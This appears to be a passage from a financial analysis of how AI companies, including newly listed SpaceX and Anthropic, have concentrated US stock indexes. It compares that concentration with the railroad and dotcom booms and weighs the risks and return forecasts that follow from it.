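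Newly listed companies are a harder case because they have few tradable shares and no smaller index to leave. Chris Murray and Sammon compared IPOs that entered the CRSP indexes by the fast route with IPOs that waited for a regular review. According to Mellon's *Market Observations*, the fast-tracked shares returned 5% more than expected around their entry, but most of the gain disappeared in the following weeks. An index fund that buys at the peak therefore overpays, but if the stock makes up 0.15% of the fund, a 5% overpayment costs less than 0.01% of the fund's assets.

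The same research suggests that companies respond to the rules. If a company and its bankers expect early entry, they may plan the size of the float and the timing of lock-ups around it, since index funds will buy more shares as the float grows, whatever the price. This seems a more lasting concern than the bump, because SpaceX's insiders hold far more stock than the company sold in June.

SpaceX's shares rose only 0.15% on the day of the Russell purchases, which is consistent with traders having bought in advance, though one day's move doesn't prove it. Carsten Hesse of the bank Berenberg expected even less pressure on Anthropic's shares because its later entry dates gave investors more time to prepare, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026).

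The steady flow of savings into index funds may matter more for concentration than any single entry. Hao Jiang, Dimitri Vayanos and Lu Zheng argue in *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms* that money flowing into S&P 500 funds raises the share prices of the largest companies by a greater percentage than the rest, even though the funds divide it in proportion to size. In their model, investors who think a very large company is overpriced are reluctant to bet against it, because the position would have to be large and its risk would be hard to offset with other shares. Index funds' buying therefore moves that company's price further. Consistent with the model, they found that the biggest companies in the S&P 500 rose most after money flowed into funds that track it. If they are right, index funds have added to concentration chiefly through companies already in the index, such as Nvidia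 and Apple.

### Which indexes had admitted SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX began trading on 12 June and Anthropic on 19 November. The table gives their position on 5 December 2026.

| Index | SpaceX entered | SpaceX weight | Anthropic enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRSP US Total Market | Five days after its IPO | 0.15% | Late November, if the five-day rule applied |
| Russell 1000 | After the close on 26 June | 0.13% (30 June) | After the close on 11 December, if eligible |
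| MSCI USA | 29 June | Not published | 1 December |
| Nasdaq-100 | 7 July | About 1.3% | 21 December |
| S&P 500 | Not admitted | 0% | Not admitted |

The Russell weight is taken from Vanguard's Russell 1000 fund. SpaceX's Russell entry came two weeks after its debut, not roughly one week after, as a Bloomberg report in Business Standard said. Asianet Newsable reported the entry date from FTSE Russell's formal notice. The five-day rule would have brought SpaceX in sooner, but its IPO fell so close to the regular June reshuffle that FTSE Russell combined its entry with the reshuffle.

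Anthropic had the same calendar problem in December. Nasdaq announced on 3 December, Anthropic's tenth trading day, that the company would join the Nasdaq-100. Under the standard timetable it would have entered on 11 December, but Nasdaq delayed the addition until the annual reshuffle ten days later. MSCI scheduled its addition of Anthropic for 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

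Anthropic's weight in the Nasdaq-100 was still unknown. Funds tracking the index hold more than $800 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cited market estimates that these funds would buy about $6 billion of the stock, which implies a weight of about 0.75%. Parekh's *AI: Feeding the Geese Again* (2026) reported that JPMorgan expected them to buy more than $12 billion, which implies at least 1.5%. The estimates may differ partly because they were made at different times, as the share price rose by nearly half in the six trading days to 3 December.

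EconoTimes reported that up to 303 million more Anthropic securities could become available for sale on 15 December. That is four days too late for the Russell reshuffle, so FTSE Russell would count them at a later quarterly review.

Anthropic can't meet the S&P 500's 12-month requirement until November 2027. SpaceX meets it in June 2027. By then, expiring lock-ups should have raised its float above 10%, but it will also need a profit in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined.

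## How close is the comparison with the railroads and later booms?

Hartnett's railroad comparison comes from a chart of five earlier booms. *Market Concentration from Railroads to AI* (Thompson, 2026) listed the same peaks a month after Hartnett's note. Some of the groups compared are whole industries, while the Nifty Fifty is a list of about fifty companies and Japan is a country.

| Boom | Group counted | Peak share | Share of | What followed |
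|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1880s | The railroad industry | 63% | US market | Falling freight rates, a banking crisis and a recession from 1882 to 1885 |
| Early 20th century | Industrial and utility companies | 36% | US market | The 1929 crash; the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 89% by 1932 |
| Nifty Fifty, early 1970s | About 50 large growth companies | 40% | US market | The S&P 500 lost 48% in 1973–74 |
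| Japan, late 1980s | All Japanese shares | 44% | World market | The Nikkei 225 lost over 60% by 1992 |
| TMT, late 1990s | Technology, media and telecoms | 41% | US market | The S&P 500 lost 49% by October 2002 |

These booms all ended badly, but a chart of bubbles includes only booms that did. It leaves out long periods when a few companies stayed dominant. Finaeon, which supplied the bank's historical data, describes one such period in *Is Market Concentration an Anomaly?* (2026). It lasted from 1929 to 1964 and was led by General Motors, IBM and U.S. Steel.

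### What the percentages measure

According to the source line that Jackson reproduced, Japan's 44% is a share of world stocks, while the figures for every other boom on the chart are shares of the US market. An investor could have owned a wide range of Japanese banks, carmakers and retailers, and all of those shares would have counted toward the 44%. Without Japan, the highest share since the railroads is the 41% for TMT.

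The AI figure has a different mismatch. Its starting point of 40% is a share of the S&P 500, not of the whole US market. CFA Institute's *A Guide for Investment Analysts* (2024), an introduction to old market data, puts the S&P 500 at roughly 80% of the whole market's value. On that basis, adding $3.75 trillion of listings would bring the thirteen AI companies to about 35% of the US market, compared with 44% of the S&P 500. If the S&P 500 covers 90% of the market, the result is about 40%. Both are below the TMT peak. Hartnett's own 48% would shrink to between 39% and 43%, close to the Nifty Fifty and TMT and no longer "easily" past them. (This assumes that the historical figures include small companies, as the source line implies.)

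The present looks more extreme by number of companies, though, because only ten make up the AI group's 40%, while TMT covered hundreds. The ten largest companies' share of the market is easier to compare across eras because the number of companies is fixed. That share had already set a record before any of the 2026 listings. Morningstar's *Stock Market Concentration Has Surpassed Its 1930s Peak* puts it at 37.7% of US market value at the end of October 2025, just above the 37.3% of May 1932, which came near the bottom of the market after the crash. In 1963 the share peaked at 30%, according to Morgan Stanley research cited in Carson Group's *Market Concentration*.

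In the railroad era, the ten most valuable US companies made up a smaller share of the value of the top 500 than they did in 2024. Advisor Perspectives' *Is Stock Market Too Concentrated* (2024) reproduced a series of this share by Bryan Taylor, chief economist of Global Financial Data. The 2024 level was the highest since the series began in 1875. Railroads dominated the market as an industry, but their value was spread over more companies.

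Hartnett's claim that only the railroads were ever larger also needs a starting date. Finaeon estimates that banks and other financial companies made up over 90% of US market value between 1790 and 1840, because hardly any other kind of company had shares to trade.

### Deutsche Bank's count of 19 technologies

Deutsche Bank reached the same ranking by a different method. It studied 19 technologies over 200 years and measured each one's share of the value of the 100 largest US companies. AI made up about 37% in 2025 and about 30% at the time of the study, and only the railways had ever had a larger share.

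Deutsche Bank's figures are only slightly lower than Bank of America's, but the two banks' definitions differ by much more than that suggests. Deutsche Bank measures shares of the 100 largest companies. These are worth less than the whole S&P 500, so any group of giants makes up a larger share of them than of the index. If the 100 largest account for 70% of the index, the AI Big 10's 40.4% of the S&P 500 in May would be about 58% of the 100 largest. Deutsche Bank's 30% would be only 21% of the S&P 500, about as much as Nvidia, Alphabet and Apple together in May.

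Deutsche Bank must therefore have counted far less value as AI. It may have left out some of the ten (Apple and Tesla are the obvious candidates) or counted only part of each company's business. Hartnett's 48% is also higher because it included three companies that were still private in May.

The 100 largest companies also made up nearly all of the main US exchange in the nineteenth century, whereas now they are a small fraction of the companies listed. Alfred Cowles, the economist who reconstructed early US share prices in the 1930s, had fewer than 100 stocks in his index for any year before 1899, according to CFA Institute.

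### Where the 63% comes from

In an October 2026 issue of the Flow Show, Hartnett linked the 63% figure to a boom that ended in 1881, according to Bu Shuqing's (卜淑情) summary in the Chinese report *美银Hartnett：2000年3月“科网泡沫”峰值前6个月，只有科技和通信板块在涨，和当下“如出一辙”*. Other accounts date the peak differently. Jackson linked it to a railroad bust in the 1890s, and Visual Capitalist's *Visualizing 200 Years of U.S. Stock Market Sectors* puts railroads above 60% of the market during the building boom of 1868–73.

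The number almost certainly comes from Global Financial Data (also known as Finaeon), which the bank's chart credits. Carson Group, using the same data, gives a peak share of nearly 63% for transports, "mainly railroads". Global Financial Data's *200 Years of the United States Stock Market in One Graph* includes canals and local tramways in that sector, so the railroads' own share would have been somewhat lower.

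*Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) also puts railroads at 63% of the US market, but at the start of 1900. This does not confirm Global Financial Data's 63%, because the two figures are for dates almost twenty years apart. For 1900, Global Financial Data puts all transports at only 38%, which is 25 percentage points lower, according to the table that Hedge Fund Alpha reprinted from Visual Capitalist.

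| Data | Companies counted | Market | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Financial Data | All transports | US shares, including many banks | Peak | 63% |
| Global Financial Data | All transports | US shares, including many banks | 1900 | 38% |
| Dimson and colleagues | Railroads | Listed US companies | Start of 1900 | 63% |
| Cowles | Railroads | New York Stock Exchange | 1871 | About 90% |
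| Cowles | Railroads | New York Stock Exchange | 1900 | Almost 75% |

Much of the spread comes from whether banks and insurers are counted. Most of them traded over the counter, directly between dealers rather than on an exchange, and Cowles left them out. Global Financial Data includes them and puts finance at about 20% of the market from the Civil War to the Great Depression. Without finance, its transport peak rises from 63% to 79%, which lies between Cowles's figures for 1871 and 1900. So 63% is a believable peak for a market that includes the banks.

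The same correction raises the 1900 figure only from 38% to 47.5%, still far below the others. Global Financial Data may be counting many more companies that traded away from the main exchange. Cowles believed that 80% or more of market value was on the New York Stock Exchange, but Hannah (2015), in *Rethinking Corporate Finance Fables*, put the majority of quoted US shares outside it in 1914. If that was already true in 1900, figures based on the exchange exaggerate the railroads' share. (The 38% is also hard to square with Global Financial Data's own statement that railroads were over half the market until 1900.)

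None of these sources gives a separate figure for 1881. Going by Cowles's numbers, the railroads' share of the exchange seems to have peaked earlier, since almost nothing else traded there in 1871 and other industries joined later. But if the railroads really did make up over half the market for 35 years, the exact year doesn't matter much, because a share that stays so high through several busts is of little use for deciding when to sell.

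Britain's experience was similar. Transports passed 50% of the market in the Railway Mania of the 1840s and stayed near half for the rest of the century, according to Global Financial Data's *Finance and Transports in Britain in the 1800s*. They remained that large even though railway shares lost two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1849, according to Credit Suisse's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2015*, in a crash that ruined many investors.

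### Why the railroads' share was so high

The railroads' share was high partly because so few other businesses had listed. Cowles's index began in 1871 with just under 50 stocks. Gas and electric utilities began to appear in the 1880s, and industrial companies only after 1890. Plenty of factories existed, but families or partners owned many of them. Credit Suisse notes that even in 1900, families owned a higher proportion of manufacturers than they do today. A railroad needed more money than most families could raise, so it had to sell shares and bonds to the public.

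If railroads are worth $63 in a stock market worth $100, and unlisted factories and shops are worth another $200, the railroads make up 63% of the market but only 21% of the value of all business. If the owners then list $100 worth of the factories, the railroads' share of the market halves to 31.5%, even though the railroads are still worth $63.

Something like this happened from the mid-1880s, when the US stock market began a long expansion in size and range (O'Sullivan, 2015, *The Expansion of the U.S. Stock Market, 1885–1930*). Hartnett's projection involves the same effect in the opposite direction. Listing SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, which already existed in May, raises the AI group's measured share without making the businesses any bigger.

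The AI companies are much larger relative to the economy than the railroads were. US railroad shares were worth $1.2 billion in 1871 and railroad bonds $1.5 billion, according to Taylor's *The Growth of Railroads in the United States*. Later estimates put US gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's annual output) for that year at around $8 billion, so the shares were worth about 15% of GDP, and the shares and bonds together about a third. The AI Big 10 were worth $27.2 trillion in May 2026, or nearly 90% of US GDP, although they earn much of their profit abroad. If AI share prices halved, shareholders would lose far more relative to the economy than they did when railroad shares halved in the 1870s, although the railroads' lenders had more at stake than their shareholders.

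Railroad shares also did better after 1900 than their place on the chart suggests. Railroads have fallen from 63% of the US market in 1900 to less than 1%, but Dimson and colleagues found that their shares beat both the US market and newer transport and technology rivals over the whole period. An industry's share of the market can shrink while its investors earn good returns, because they collect dividends as new industries list and grow. Starting in 1900 makes the railroads' record look better, since the great railroad failures came earlier. An investor who bought in 1881, when Hartnett dates the 63% share, went straight into a slump.

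### The busts of 1873 and 1881

Railroad building sped up after the Civil War, which had held it back. Companies laid 35,000 miles of track between the end of the war and 1873, more than doubling the network, according to *The Railroads*, an encyclopedia history. They laid most of it after 1868, when governments were offering subsidies and free land. Some of the new lines opened up the West and South, but others ran alongside existing railroads to take their traffic or put financial pressure on their owners.

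Bonds paid for much of the railroad construction, and many of the buyers were European. Hartnett, as relayed by Bu Shuqing, says the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 tightened American credit as European investors took their money home. Jay Cooke & Company, the bank selling bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, failed in September 1873. About 115 railroads went bankrupt over the next 12 months.

Hartnett describes a share boom before this bust, with railroad shares tripling between 1861 and 1872. Shares did rise that much, but Taylor places the main rise between 1861 and 1864, during the war. Most of the gain was therefore about nine years old when the crash came. Track and debt, rather than share prices, grew quickly just before 1873, so the episode resembles a credit crisis more than the end of a share mania.

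The boom that ended in 1881 fits the usual picture of a bubble better. Railroad shares rose about two and a half times from 1877, and construction quadrupled in four years, leaving more track than the traffic could support. Freight rates fell, and revenue and profits collapsed. The banking panic that followed didn't come until 1884, about three years after shares peaked. The recession of 1882–85 was the third longest in US history.

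Falling freight rates did so much damage because most of a railroad's costs were fixed. Once the track is built, running one more wagon costs very little, so competing lines will cut their prices far below what they need to repay their lenders. Suppose a railroad takes in $100 a year, spends $65 on running the line and $25 on interest, and keeps $10. If rates fall 5% a year, the pace Hartnett cites, and traffic and costs stay the same, revenue after two years is about $90 and almost no profit is left. After a third year, the railroad can't pay its interest in full.

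By the mid-1870s, railroads were already looking for ways to stop rate wars, yet they built even faster from 1877. Each company could gain from a new line if its rivals held back, but had little reason to expect them to.

### Hartnett's October comparison

By October 2026 Hartnett was calling AI the biggest bubble since the railroads. He also listed ways it differed from them, most of which suggested that the AI boom had further to run.

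Railroad investment peaked at about 5% of US GDP in the boom that ended in 1873. Hartnett expected spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, to reach 3.5–4% of GDP in 2027, or well over $1 trillion.

The comparison probably understates the size of the AI boom, because the railroad figure covers an industry while the hyperscaler figure covers a few companies and leaves out smaller data-centre firms, chip factories and new power stations. AI chips also become outdated within years, while track lasts for decades, so a data-centre owner has much less time to earn back the money. Hartnett's two most striking railroad numbers come from different booms, the 5% from the one that ended in 1873 and the 63% from the one that ended in 1881.

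His second reason for thinking the booms differed was that freight rates fell by 5% a year in the railroad era, whereas semiconductor prices were still rising in October. Rising chip prices suggest a shortage of chips rather than a glut. But they aren't equivalent to freight rates, because railroads sold freight service, while hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Amazon buy chips. More expensive chips raise their costs, as more expensive steel rails would have raised a railroad's. The closest match to the freight rate is the price that customers pay for computing and AI services, which Hartnett's comparison doesn't include.

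Chip prices measure the income of Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Micron, the four chipmakers in the AI Big 10. Even for them, a high price today is weak evidence about whether a glut will follow, because excess capacity becomes visible only after builders finish the projects they have started.

Hartnett was more worried about how the railroad booms had ended. Both busts came with a credit failure, a sudden shortage of cash and an outflow of capital caused by events abroad. He saw early signs of all three in 2026, pointing to the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default, the exchange rate between the Australian dollar and the yen (a common gauge of investors' appetite for risk), and the French bond market. Oracle is the most convincing parallel because it is a large borrower in the middle of a building boom. The French parallel is weaker because European money left the United States in 1873,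 while investors who sell French bonds might well move their money into American assets.

The railroad comparison undercuts Hartnett's own argument most on bond yields. In May he wrote that a surge in yields is how bubbles end. In October he noted that government bond yields had been falling in both railroad booms, which was "clearly not" the case now, with the 10-year US yield at 5.33%, its highest since 2002. He meant this as a warning that AI lacked a support the railroads had. But it also means that the railroads, the only boom on his chart with a share above 48%, collapsed twice without a surge in yields, because of too much track and a loss of credit.

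The evidence for those falling yields is weak. CFA Institute warns analysts not to trust the standard series of US government bond yields before the First World War. The government was repaying its debt from about 1877, so the supply of bonds kept shrinking, and banks held many of them to back the banknotes they issued. Yields under those conditions are a poor guide to what railroads paid to borrow. The record for long corporate bonds is reliable back to the Civil War and would be a better test.

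Hartnett also compared the market with the technology boom. In the six months before the peak of March 2000, technology shares rose more than 40%, shares in makers of everyday consumer goods fell 30%, and every sector outside technology and telecoms lost ground. He thought October 2026 looked almost identical, with 300 of the S&P 500's members trading below their average price of the past 200 days. The resemblance can't be used to predict a peak, because he could pick out those six months only by knowing when the boom ended. But the technology boom, unlike the railroads, does fit his argument about yields. The 10-year US yield rose from under 5% at the start of 1999 to almost 6.8% in January 2000, two months before shares peaked.

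## Does a concentrated market earn less or carry more risk?

Warnings about concentration often combine the claim that an index becomes riskier when a few companies make up more of it with the claim that it will earn less in the years ahead. The evidence for higher risk is much stronger than the evidence for lower returns. In standard financial theory, a riskier index should if anything earn more on average, because investors demand a reward for bearing risk, unless buyers have overlooked the risk or paid too much.

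### What a fall in AI shares would cost

A group's contribution to an index's loss is its weight multiplied by its fall. If the AI Big 10 make up 40% of the S&P 500 and lose half their value while every other stock stays flat, the index falls 20%. At Hartnett's 48%, it falls 24%. The table also includes 43.8%, the weight that the three listings would produce at late-May valuations, and shows what happens if other stocks fall too.

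| AI group's weight | Other shares flat | Other shares fall 10% | Other shares fall 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20.0% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| 43.8% | 21.9% | 27.5% | 36.0% |
| 48% | 24.0% | 29.2% | 37.0% |

Raising the AI group's weight from 40% to 48% adds at most four percentage points to the loss, while a 25% fall in the other shares adds 13 to 15. So the size of the AI group matters less than whether its losses spread to other shares.

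### The effective number of stocks

The number of companies in an index says little about how well it spreads risk. A better measure is the effective number of stocks, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights:

effective number = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

If an index holds four companies at 25% each, the squared weights add up to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, so the effective number is 4. If one company grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the squared weights add up to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52 and the effective number drops to 1.9. The index is then about as concentrated as one with two equal members.

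The weights are squared because that is how they enter the calculation of an index's risk. If all shares are equally volatile and move independently, the index's volatility is that of a single share divided by the square root of the effective number. If each share typically swings by 40% a year, the equally weighted index would swing by 20% and the lopsided one by 29%.

The effective number for the S&P 500 had dropped below 54 by early May 2026, according to Macro Notes (2026), in *The $3 Trillion Quarter*, an anonymous investment newsletter. The 7 May weights of the AI Big 10 point to a lower number. Even if all the other companies were the same size, the result would be about 45. (Treating Alphabet's two classes of shares as separate companies would raise it to about 51, which may explain part of the difference.)

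Adding SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic at full value would raise the effective number from about 45 to about 47. Each would be smaller than Nvidia or Apple and would dilute the weights of both. By this measure, the listings would make the index slightly less concentrated, even though the AI group's share would rise by three points. The measure is based only on the companies' sizes, not on whether their share prices rise and fall together.

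### Why AI companies diversify each other so little

Correlation measures how closely two shares move together, from 0 for unrelated shares to 1 for shares that move in lockstep. A portfolio of N equal, equally volatile holdings with an average correlation of ρ carries as much risk as this number of unrelated holdings:

1 / (1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ)

If the returns of ten companies have a correlation of 0.7 with one another (a figure assumed for illustration), the ten provide only as much diversification as 1.37 unrelated companies. Adding three more companies of the same kind raises that number to 1.38, so the newcomers would add almost no diversification.

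AI companies are likely to move together because so many of them depend on the same spending. Cambridge Associates estimated that five hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) were on course to make about $760 billion of capital investments in 2026. Much of that money goes to chipmakers such as Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Micron. All of the AI Big 10 except Apple and Tesla are therefore buyers or sellers in the same building boom, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the data centres it produces. If customers pay less for AI than expected, the AI developers lose revenue, the hyperscalers have less reason to build, and the chipmakers lose orders.

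Some news would affect the companies differently. If the hyperscalers merely became more cautious about spending, they would keep more cash while the chipmakers lost sales, and their shares might well move in opposite directions. Owning both groups therefore offers some protection against a pause in building, but not against weak demand for AI.

Buying other kinds of company doesn't necessarily reduce an investor's exposure to AI. Cambridge Associates cites Empirical Research Partners' basket of 48 large stocks that benefit from AI spending, which includes metals companies, utilities and makers of capital equipment as well as chip companies. The basket supplied 42% of the market's return over 12 months and was forecast to supply nearly half of 2026 profit growth. An investor who swapped Nvidia for a power company could still have been betting on data centres. Cambridge Associates expects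 some electrical and grid companies to hold up better, however, because they also gain from the electrification of industry.

Foreign shares have a similar problem. The five largest companies outside the United States in mid-2026 were TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, ASML and Tencent, and all five benefit from AI, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Fueled the Market's Q2 Comeback* (2026).

Bonds have traditionally cushioned falls in shares. El-Erian argues in *Portfolio Regime Change?* (2026) that they have become less reliable, because heavy borrowing by the US government and AI companies is pushing bond prices down. US government bonds did offset some of the losses when technology shares fell in November. But they would be least useful if a surge in yields ended the boom, as Hartnett expected in May, because bond prices would fall along with shares.

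Diversification still has a good long-run record. Dimson and colleagues found that shares and bonds have each lost more than 70% after inflation several times since 1900, while a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds has never lost more than half. They also found that investors in the vast majority of countries did better, for the risk they took, by investing globally and hedging currency risk than by investing only in their own country.

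### Do concentrated markets earn less?

The most direct study of the US record, Mauboussin and Callahan's *Stock Market Concentration* (2024), found no simple rule that concentration lowers returns. It examined the rise in the ten largest companies' share of the US market, from 14% in 2014 to 27% at the end of 2023. According to Morgan Stanley, where Mauboussin and Callahan worked, the study covers 75 years, compares the United States with other countries and checks whether corporate performance justified the increase. McGeever's *U.S. stock concentration* reports that average returns were higher while concentration was rising than while it was falling.

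That result is partly arithmetic. Suppose the ten largest companies make up 30% of a market and rise 20% while the rest rise 5%. The market gains 9.5% and becomes more concentrated. If the ten fall 20% instead, the market loses 2.5% and becomes less concentrated. Rising concentration and good returns go together here because both come from the success of the largest companies. An investor who knows only that concentration is high today doesn't know whether those companies will rise or fall next, so the finding is a poor guide to future returns.

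Mauboussin and Callahan also said concentration may have been too low in the past. If so, part of the increase since 2014 was a return to a sensible level, and there is no reason to expect that part to reverse.

Dimson, Marsh and Staunton have a much broader record, with annual returns for 35 markets, many of them going back to 1900. Their 2025 yearbook put US concentration at its highest in 92 years, according to Investment News. But Investment Officer quoted Dimson as saying that "peak concentration is not necessarily a sell signal". Dimson was more interested in how long markets take to recover, and Investment Officer cited Japan after 1989 and the dotcom crash as cases where markets recovered very slowly after a sector's dominance ended.

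Those are only two cases, and in both the size of the preceding boom may matter more than how few companies led it. Dimson and colleagues also find in the 2026 yearbook that bubbles don't necessarily lead to weak long-term returns. Marsh expects US shares to return about as much as those elsewhere over the next 20 years, Investment Officer reported in March 2026. That forecast implies that US shares won't keep outperforming over that period, but it doesn't predict a crash.

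Concentration has failed as a timing tool in both directions. The ten largest US companies passed their dotcom-era share of the market by late 2020, and anyone who sold then missed several years of exceptional gains, according to Morningstar's *US stock market concentration has surpassed its 1930s peak. Should investors worry?* Selling at the previous concentration record, near the market low of 1932, would also have been a mistake. The market had not become similarly concentrated before the 2008 financial crisis, according to Morningstar's *Chart of the Week*.

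### Goldman Sachs's ten-year forecast

In October 2024 Goldman Sachs made the best-known forecast that concentration would hold returns down. David Kostin and other strategists at the bank expected the S&P 500 to return 3% a year over the next decade, including dividends, compared with 13% over the previous decade and 11% over the long term. They gave the index a 72% chance of trailing US government bonds and a 33% chance of lagging inflation (ThinkAdvisor, *Decade of Big S&P 500 Gains Is Over, Goldman Strategists Say*, 2024). The low end of their range was a loss of 1% a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The S&P 500's decade of eye-popping returns is over*, 2024).

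*High market concentration is dampening long-term returns, says Goldman Sachs* (2024) reported that Goldman Sachs had recently added concentration to its model, alongside measures such as share valuations. The forecast return was about 1% a year after inflation, worse than roughly 93% of the ten-year periods since 1930, according to *S&P 500's decade of big gains is over, Goldman says* (2024). Most of those periods overlap. Only nine separate decades fit between 1930 and 2024, which is very little evidence for estimating the effects of several variables at once.

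The forecast has done badly so far. The S&P 500 closed at about 5,719 in late September 2024, according to Semenova (2024). On 3 November 2026 it was at 7,572.74, according to the market ticker on Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). That is a gain of 32%, or about 14% a year before dividends. Even a 10% fall from there would leave a gain of nearly 9% a year.

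Two years is too short to judge a ten-year forecast, though. An investment that returns 3% a year for ten years gains 34% in total, almost exactly what the index had already gained. For the forecast to come true, the S&P 500 would have to return roughly nothing, dividends included, from November 2026 until late 2034. That's possible, since shares have gone long periods without gains before, but Goldman Sachs did not predict a boom followed by eight years of no returns.

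The forecast still has a sensible basis, since very large companies eventually run out of room to outgrow everyone else. If the ten largest, which made up 41% of the S&P 500 in May 2026, gained 10% more each year than the rest of the index, they would make up 64% of it after ten years, about the share railroads held at their peak on Hartnett's chart. At some point their growth has to slow towards that of the market. However, this argument can't be used to predict when that will happen, and slower growth lowers shareholders' returns only if share prices already assume faster growth.

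### The reply that large companies earn large profits

People who defend a concentrated market usually point to the largest companies' profits. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500 earned 34% of the index's profits in May, double the top ten's share in 1996, according to Lichtenberg. Most of their 41% weight in the index therefore reflects existing profits.

The seven-point gap still meant that investors were paying about 35% more for a dollar of profit from the ten largest companies than for a dollar from the rest. Each group's share of value divided by its share of profits was 1.21 for the ten (41/34) and 0.89 for the rest (59/66). If the 35% premium disappeared and profits stayed the same, the ten would lose about 26% of their value and the index nearly 11%.

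The premium is reasonable if the ten companies' profits grow about 3% a year faster than the rest for ten years, or 6% a year faster for five, assuming similar dividends. Neither pace is outlandish for companies that have doubled their share of profits since 1996. Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei, whose work Lichtenberg describes, gives a reason to expect their lead to last. New technologies have tended to strengthen large companies, which have the money and organisation to use them first. The top 1% of US firms now make around 80% of sales, up from roughly 60% in the 1960s and 1970s.

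Prices in 2000 were much harder to defend. Technology shares then cost 58 times the profits expected for the coming year, against about 25 times in May 2026, according to Jeff Buchbinder of the investment firm LPL Financial. They would have had to fall 57% to reach the 2026 ratio. The market was also much less concentrated in 2000, when the ten largest companies made up only 23% of the S&P 500, according to Macro Notes. The danger now is that profits won't last, rather than that investors are paying too much for them.

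One reason for doubt is that the AI boom inflates the group's combined profits. Suppose a hyperscaler pays $100 for chips that cost $40 to make. The chipmaker reports a $60 profit immediately, while the hyperscaler spreads its $100 cost over five years and deducts only $20 in the first. Together they report $40 more profit that year, before any customer has paid for AI. The hyperscaler deducts the remaining $80 over the next four years, but profits from new chip sales hide those deductions in the group's total as long as spending keeps growing.

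The deferred costs are large. Cambridge Associates estimates that the five hyperscalers' buildings and equipment could approach $2 trillion by 2030. Writing that off over five years would cost about $400 billion a year, roughly what the five earned in 2025. They need a lot of new AI revenue just to maintain their profits.

The new listings also weaken the reply, because they add a lot of market value but little profit. SpaceX made a loss in 2025, and OpenAI lost $7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar. Adding them to the largest companies in the index widens the gap between that group's share of market value and its share of profits.

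### What official bodies said, and who would lose

The broadest official estimate of AI's share of the market comes from the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July. AI companies made up around half of the S&P 500, up from around a quarter in 2022. The Bank used a wider list than Hartnett's ten, based on the holdings of AI-focused investment funds. On that definition, AI had already reached about 48% of the index without any of the three newcomers in it. (The Bank applied the index's June 2026 membership to every date, so its figure for 2022 doesn't describe the index as it stood then.)

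Bank staff then worked through a scenario in which disappointment about AI's profits causes the US stock market to fall 45% over six quarters. If AI companies were half of the market and all other shares held steady, AI shares would have to fall 90% to cause that drop, so the scenario assumes that losses spread widely. It also assumes that the gap between companies' and governments' borrowing costs widens by 3.5 percentage points. UK output would be 2.2 percentage points lower. Share prices account for only about 36% of that effect, and more expensive credit accounts for about half.

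The Bank judged that a fall in shares alone was unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly, and UK banks had already passed tests severe enough to cover one. It was more worried about investors using borrowed money. Hedge funds' borrowing from the banks that finance their share trading had risen around 40% in a year to a record, and some funds had concentrated their bets on chipmakers. If those funds lost heavily on the shares, they might have to sell government bonds to raise cash.

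Small investors face a similar problem with leveraged exchange-traded funds, which aim to multiply a share's or index's daily move. A fund that doubles the daily move holds $200 of shares for every $100 of investors' money. If the shares fall 10%, it has $180 of shares and $80 of investors' money, so it must sell $20 of shares to bring its holding down to $160, twice the investors' money. These funds therefore sell when markets fall. The Bank thought they could worsen a fall, even though they held only about $200 billion in the United States, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary share funds.

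The European Central Bank (ECB) was concerned that the share portfolios of pension funds, insurers and investment funds had become concentrated in a few large US companies, especially AI companies, and that sudden losses could force these institutions to sell (*Financial Stability Review, May 2026*, 2026). In November, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) judged that banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their links to these institutions.

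Lenders are also exposed. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) officials Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) listed an AI-driven fall as one of three leading risks. The IMF had reviewed 14 "circular" deals since 2023, in which AI companies finance and buy from one another. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a company that had promised this spending got into trouble, its suppliers would lose expected sales and the value of their investment in it at the same time, and the debt behind the deals would look less safe.

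In the IMF's adverse scenario, the world's banks held up overall, but banks with 22% of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The IMF recommended limits on borrowing in AI and private credit, including bank lending to both.

Shareholders would bear most of the direct losses from a fall in the AI group, but few savers are as exposed as an index fund's weights suggest. Morningstar's *Is The U.S. Stock Market Too Concentrated?* reported that only 1.3% of members in Vanguard's US workplace pension plans held a single share fund and nothing else. Someone with 60% of their savings in an S&P 500 fund and 40% in bonds would lose 12% if the AI group made up 40% of the index and halved in value, or 14.4% if it made up 48%, assuming nothing else moved. That loss would hurt a person near retirement much more than a 30-year-old who is still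 buying shares every month.

People who own no shares could lose too. AI spending has supported employment, and wealthier households have spent more as their shares rose, so El-Erian expects that a loss of confidence in AI would hurt the wider US and world economies.

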